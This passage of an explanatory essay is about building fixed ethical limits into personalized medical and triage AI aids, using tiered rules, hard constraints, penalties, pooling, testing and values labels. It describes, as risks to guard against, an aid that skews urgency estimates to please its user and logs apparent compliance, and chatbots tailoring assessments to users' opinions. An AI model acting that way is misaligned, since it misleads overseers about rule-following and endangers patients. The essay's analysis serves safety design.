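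How much harm that does depends on what the floor applies to. If it limits only what the aid recommends, the doctor can ignore the aid, speak to the wife and answer for it afterwards. If the aid makes the decision without human involvement, it will turn to the brother every time, and no doctor will be able to refuse.

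## How can a floor be built into an aid and checked?

In the hospital that asks the estranged brother, state law, the hospital's rule and the doctor's own view all bear on the same decision. Anyone who builds an aid for that hospital has to know which of them gives way. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose an order for personalized language models:

- Tier One holds restrictions on output that is very likely illegal. The company that provides the model must build them in, and nobody may lift them.
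- Tier Two holds rules that the model's provider, or an organization that builds an application on the model, chooses to add.
- Tier Three holds the user's own preferences.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. Tier Two rules can be restrictions, such as a ban on insults, or requirements, such as presenting several views on a contentious topic.

For an army's triage aid, Tier One would contain the Geneva Convention's rule on who is treated first. Tier Two might contain a protocol for saving as many lives as possible, and Tier Three the medic's attitude to danger. The wounded don't set any tier, so they depend on lawmakers and the army to consider their interests. Similarly, an American hospital that wants to stop its aids from ranking drunk drivers last would have to add that limit in Tier Two, because the federal rule on decision aids doesn't cover ranking patients by blame.

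Kirk and colleagues would have the model's provider enforce the law because the provider's limits carry over to every application. But a company that sells a general model can't be expected to know the triage rules of every army. Kirk and colleagues also point out that anyone with enough skill and computing power can build on an open model without adding limits. ALIGN ran on an open model, so only the researchers could have built Article 12 into it. Kirk and colleagues leave open how to decide which limits belong in which tier, except for what is already illegal.

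*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that universal values set the boundaries within which the model serves personal preferences. Its universal values are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which are too general to settle whom a medic should treat first.

### What the developers' rule documents fix

Two large AI developers publish similarly structured rules for their models: Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its Claude models and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) for the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. These mainly concern teenagers and how the model handles false premises, and the notes list no change to who can override what.

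Both documents distinguish between the user and the business that deploys the model. For a triage aid, the medic is the user and the army is the business.

| Who | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The user | May adjust the model within the limits that the business sets | May change style through context alone, and defaults such as objectivity by explicit instruction |
| The deploying business | May change or restrict defaults, and may give users as much freedom as it has itself | May override the user's instructions and most defaults |
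| Neither of them | May lift the seven "hard constraints" | May lift "root" rules, or "system" rules, which only OpenAI can vary |

Some of Anthropic's rules protect the user from the business that deploys Claude. Whatever the business wants, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, and refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk. It should never deceive users in ways they would object to. Using Claude to secretly correct a doctor's preference for surgery, as a hospital might, would probably break that last rule.

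The patient gets less specific protection. When a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients ask for but won't violate safety codes. That leaves a lot to the model's judgment. Claude's hard constraints cover things like weapons of mass destruction and attacks on power grids, not triage. OpenAI's root rules are mostly meant to prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of the law. An aid that sent a medic to a comrade before a stranger with worse wounds might break one of those rules, but an army shouldn't rely on the model to work that out.

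The documents also have a fallback that doesn't suit triage. *Claude's Constitution* says that refusing to act always complies with the hard constraints, and OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. Inaction works when someone asks a chatbot about nerve gas, but if a triage aid that decides on its own does nothing, neither patient gets treated. A floor for triage therefore has to allow at least one action in every case.

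A hospital also can't assume that the published limits come with the model it buys. OpenAI promises that personalization will never override any of its rules above the lowest level, called guidelines, but only in its own consumer products. It encourages other developers to do the same but doesn't require it. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models, and some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow its rules, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour.

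### Removing an option or making it costly

Askell and Carlsmith describe hard constraints as filters on the actions a model may take, whereas the model weighs its other priorities against one another. The difference matters when an operator has strong preferences, because these could outweigh the other priorities but not a hard constraint.

Suppose the medic who finds the thief and the bystander has a third option. She can stop the thief's bleeding, which takes him out of immediate danger, then treat the bystander and come back. The aid rates each option from 0 to 10 on how well it meets the most urgent medical need and how well it rewards merit. If m is the medic's merit focus, from 0 to 1, then

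score = (1 − m) × need + m × merit

| Option | Need | Merit | Score if m = 0.3 | Score if m = 0.67 | Score if m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief fully first | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Stop his bleeding, then treat the bystander | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Treat the bystander first | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 |

Without a floor, the aid sends the first medic to the thief and the other two straight to the bystander.

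A hard constraint removes the last option before the aid compares scores. The aid then recommends that the second and third medics stop the thief's bleeding and move on. The medics' values still make a difference, since the first medic would stay with him until she had finished.

A penalty leaves the option in place but lowers its score. With a penalty of 3, treating the bystander first scores 4.4 for the second medic, so it loses to stopping the bleeding. For the third medic it scores 6.2 and still wins. In this case, the penalty fails for anyone whose merit focus is above 0.75.

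The builder could raise the penalty. Any penalty above 6 would have the same effect here as a constraint, for every possible medic. But the builder can calculate this only because the three options and their ratings are known in advance. With other patients, the gap could be larger.

Penalties are better for rules that people should break when enough is at stake. An army may want its medics to keep one unit of blood in reserve, but not if a patient will die without it.

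With a hard constraint, the filter can remove the right option if the aid misjudges who is more badly hurt. It can also fail if the aid adjusts its estimates to suit its user, as chatbots adjusted their assessments to suit users' stored opinions. An aid that exaggerated the bystander's injuries to please the medic would let her treat him first, and its records would show that it had followed the rule. To prevent this, the part of the aid that estimates urgency should not have access to the medic's profile.

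Near ties are difficult too. If one patient has a 41% risk of dying within the hour and the other 40%, a strict filter removes every option except treating the first patient, although no estimate is that precise. The builder could apply the rule only when the risks differ by at least, say, 10 percentage points. The medic would then decide the close cases, but she could choose on merit even in some cases where one patient really is slightly worse off. Askell and Carlsmith accept that a line nobody can cross will sometimes give the wrong answer, because they think its reliability matters more.

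It also matters where the builder puts the rule. If both the rule and the medic's profile are in the prompt, the model has to reconcile them, and the rule works like a penalty of unknown size. It is more reliable to have the language model only score the options and let a formula choose, as Adams and colleagues do. The builder can then add the filter as a few lines of code between the scores and the choice, where no profile can change it.

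### Pulling a profile towards the group

Builders can also adjust the medic's profile instead of her options. Partial pooling, a statistical method, moves a person's estimated values towards her group's average, and moves them further when there is less data about her. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of this kind to estimate individuals' and their groups' values together from responses to the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car should spare.

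In a simple version, suppose medics favour merit in 30% of decisions on average. The variance between medics is 0.04, which means that they typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points. Each single decision has a variance of 0.25, the same as a coin toss. After n decisions, the estimate for one medic is

estimate = 0.3 + k × (her own rate − 0.3), where k = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25/n)

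If a medic favours merit 90% of the time, k is 0.62 after 10 decisions and her estimated merit focus is 0.67. After 100 decisions, k is 0.94 and the estimate is 0.86.

Pooling is useful when the aid has little data. If a new medic favours merit in her first two decisions, her own rate is 100%, and an aid that used that rate alone would tell her to treat the bystander first. The pooled estimate is 47%, and with that estimate the aid tells her to stop the thief's bleeding first, even without a floor.

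But pooling doesn't restrain a true outlier for long. After 10 decisions, the estimate for the medic with the 90% rate is 0.67, and an aid with no other limit sends her to the bystander.

Testing an aid that combines pooling with a penalty can give a misleading result. With a penalty of 3, the aid breaks the rule only if the estimate is above 0.75. For this medic, the estimate passes 0.75 at about the 19th decision. A hospital that tested her aid after 10 decisions would find that it followed the rule, but the aid would start breaking it about nine decisions later, although neither the medic nor the software had changed.

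Pooling also pulls the estimates of medics who are better than their colleagues toward the group's. If a medic never favours merit, her estimate after 10 decisions is still 0.12, enough for the aid to put the thief second whenever the injuries are equal. Every new medic starts at 0.3, whatever the law requires, so any prejudice the group shares becomes each newcomer's starting point.

### Testing whether the limits hold

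Two recent experiments suggest that written limits can weaken when a model has information about its user. In one, GPT-5.4-mini's answers regained only some of their balance when it was told to check whether the user's profile was relevant. In the other, the phone permissions experiment of 2025, personalization made Mistral, but not GPT-4o, less safe on sensitive requests. Neither experiment tested a firm prohibition or involved patients.

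In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests called Model Spec Evals, which cover as many of its rules as possible with a small number of examples. Its newer models follow the rules better than its older ones, though OpenAI notes that this is partly because it judged the old models by recent rules. Tests this broad help a developer find rules that its models often break, but they are less useful for checking whether a model follows a particular rule when the user has extreme views.

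A hospital could test that by giving the aid the same case many times while raising the merit focus from 0 to 1. With the penalty of 3, the aid would pass at every setting up to 0.75 and fail above it. Testing only the profiles of current staff could miss the failure, because a new medic might have a merit focus of 0.9.

Tests also need enough cases to catch rare breaches. If an aid breaks a rule in 1% of cases, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 randomly chosen cases without a breach (0.99³⁰⁰). A clean record on 300 cases is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but at a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, a 1% rate would still affect 100 patients. If the floor is a filter in ordinary code, engineers can read the code to check that it removes the right options, and they need the tests mainly for the urgency estimates that the filter relies on.

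### Comparing an aid with a range of experts

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a different check, taken from medical imaging, for decisions with no agreed right answer. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ or a tumour ends. Researchers therefore collect outlines from several experts and count a program as comparable to a human if its outlines fall within the experts' range over many trials.

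DARPA planned to do the same with triage. Trusted professionals would respond to difficult scenarios, and researchers would see where the algorithm's responses fell among theirs. Other triage professionals would then review decisions made by a fitted algorithm, an unfitted one and a human, without being told which was which, and say which they would delegate to.

This would catch an aid that does something no expert would do, but the comparison with imaging is weaker than it looks. A tumour has a real edge, and experts' outlines scatter around it, so an outline in the middle is probably close to the truth. When medics disagree about merit, the right answer may lie outside their range. For example, an aid that graded knee X-rays as radiologists do would fall within their range and still miss painful damage in many Black patients.

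An aid can also stay within the range of experts' choices and still recommend something every expert rejects, such as half a course of a drug that doctors give either in full or not at all.

The range also depends on how many experts take part. Suppose 5% of medics hold a defensible but unusual view. A panel of 10 has a 60% chance of including none of them, and an aid that followed the view would then look like an outlier. If 1% of medics hold an appalling view, a panel of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and the range would then include that view. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by looking at how common each response is, instead of only at the extremes. They would still have to decide how rare a response must be before it counts against an aid.

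Testing a personalized aid largely means testing its operator. If the aid copies a medic accurately, its decisions will fall within the range whenever hers do. If hers fall outside it, the result shows that she is unusual, but not whether she is better or worse than her colleagues.

### Labels that show an aid's values

Another proposal is to tell doctors and patients what an aid tends to favour. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), a paper led by Kohane in the journal NEJM AI, suggests doing this with a "Values In the Model" label. As the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* explains, some tools may put saving money first, while others favour patients' autonomy or aggressive treatment.

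The paper's example is a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. An aid set up for a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious conditions. One set up for an insurer recommends waiting. Both answers are medically defensible, so the man's doctor may not notice that money influenced them.

Part of the label would come from the developer, who would disclose any viewpoint built in on purpose. The rest would come from testing the aid on a large library of cases in which values conflict. In one case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to feed her by tube against her will. When researchers asked clinicians, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Fourteen language models also disagreed with one another. Patients, insurers, ethicists and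 others would answer the same cases, so the label could show, for example, that an aid's answers usually match those of most insurers and conflict with those of most patients.

Comparing several groups makes it easier to notice a bias that doctors share. It doesn't remove the problem, because patients can be prejudiced against other patients, and a group's majority view hides the views of its minorities. The results may also depend on how researchers describe the values at stake, as ValuePrism's did. Once the library's cases are public, developers may train new models on them, so someone has to keep writing new cases.

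A label also doesn't prevent the bias it discloses. An aid labelled "favours the medic's own unit" would still send the medic to her comrade before a stranger with worse wounds, and the stranger would never see the label.

Personalization makes labels harder to keep accurate. A label for the underlying model describes the aid before anyone has fitted it to a doctor, so each doctor's aid would need its own label, which would go out of date as the aid adapts. A more practical label might state how much the aid's recommendations can differ between the most extreme profiles it accepts, and which recommendations never change. Patients could then see what the floor guarantees, whichever doctor is on duty.

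The NEJM AI proposal would add MEDLOG, a system that records what an aid does and the clinical context. For an aid with a floor, the log should also include every option that the filter removed and what the operator did next. If doctors keep overruling the same rule, the hospital can review those cases to find out whether the doctors or the rule is at fault.
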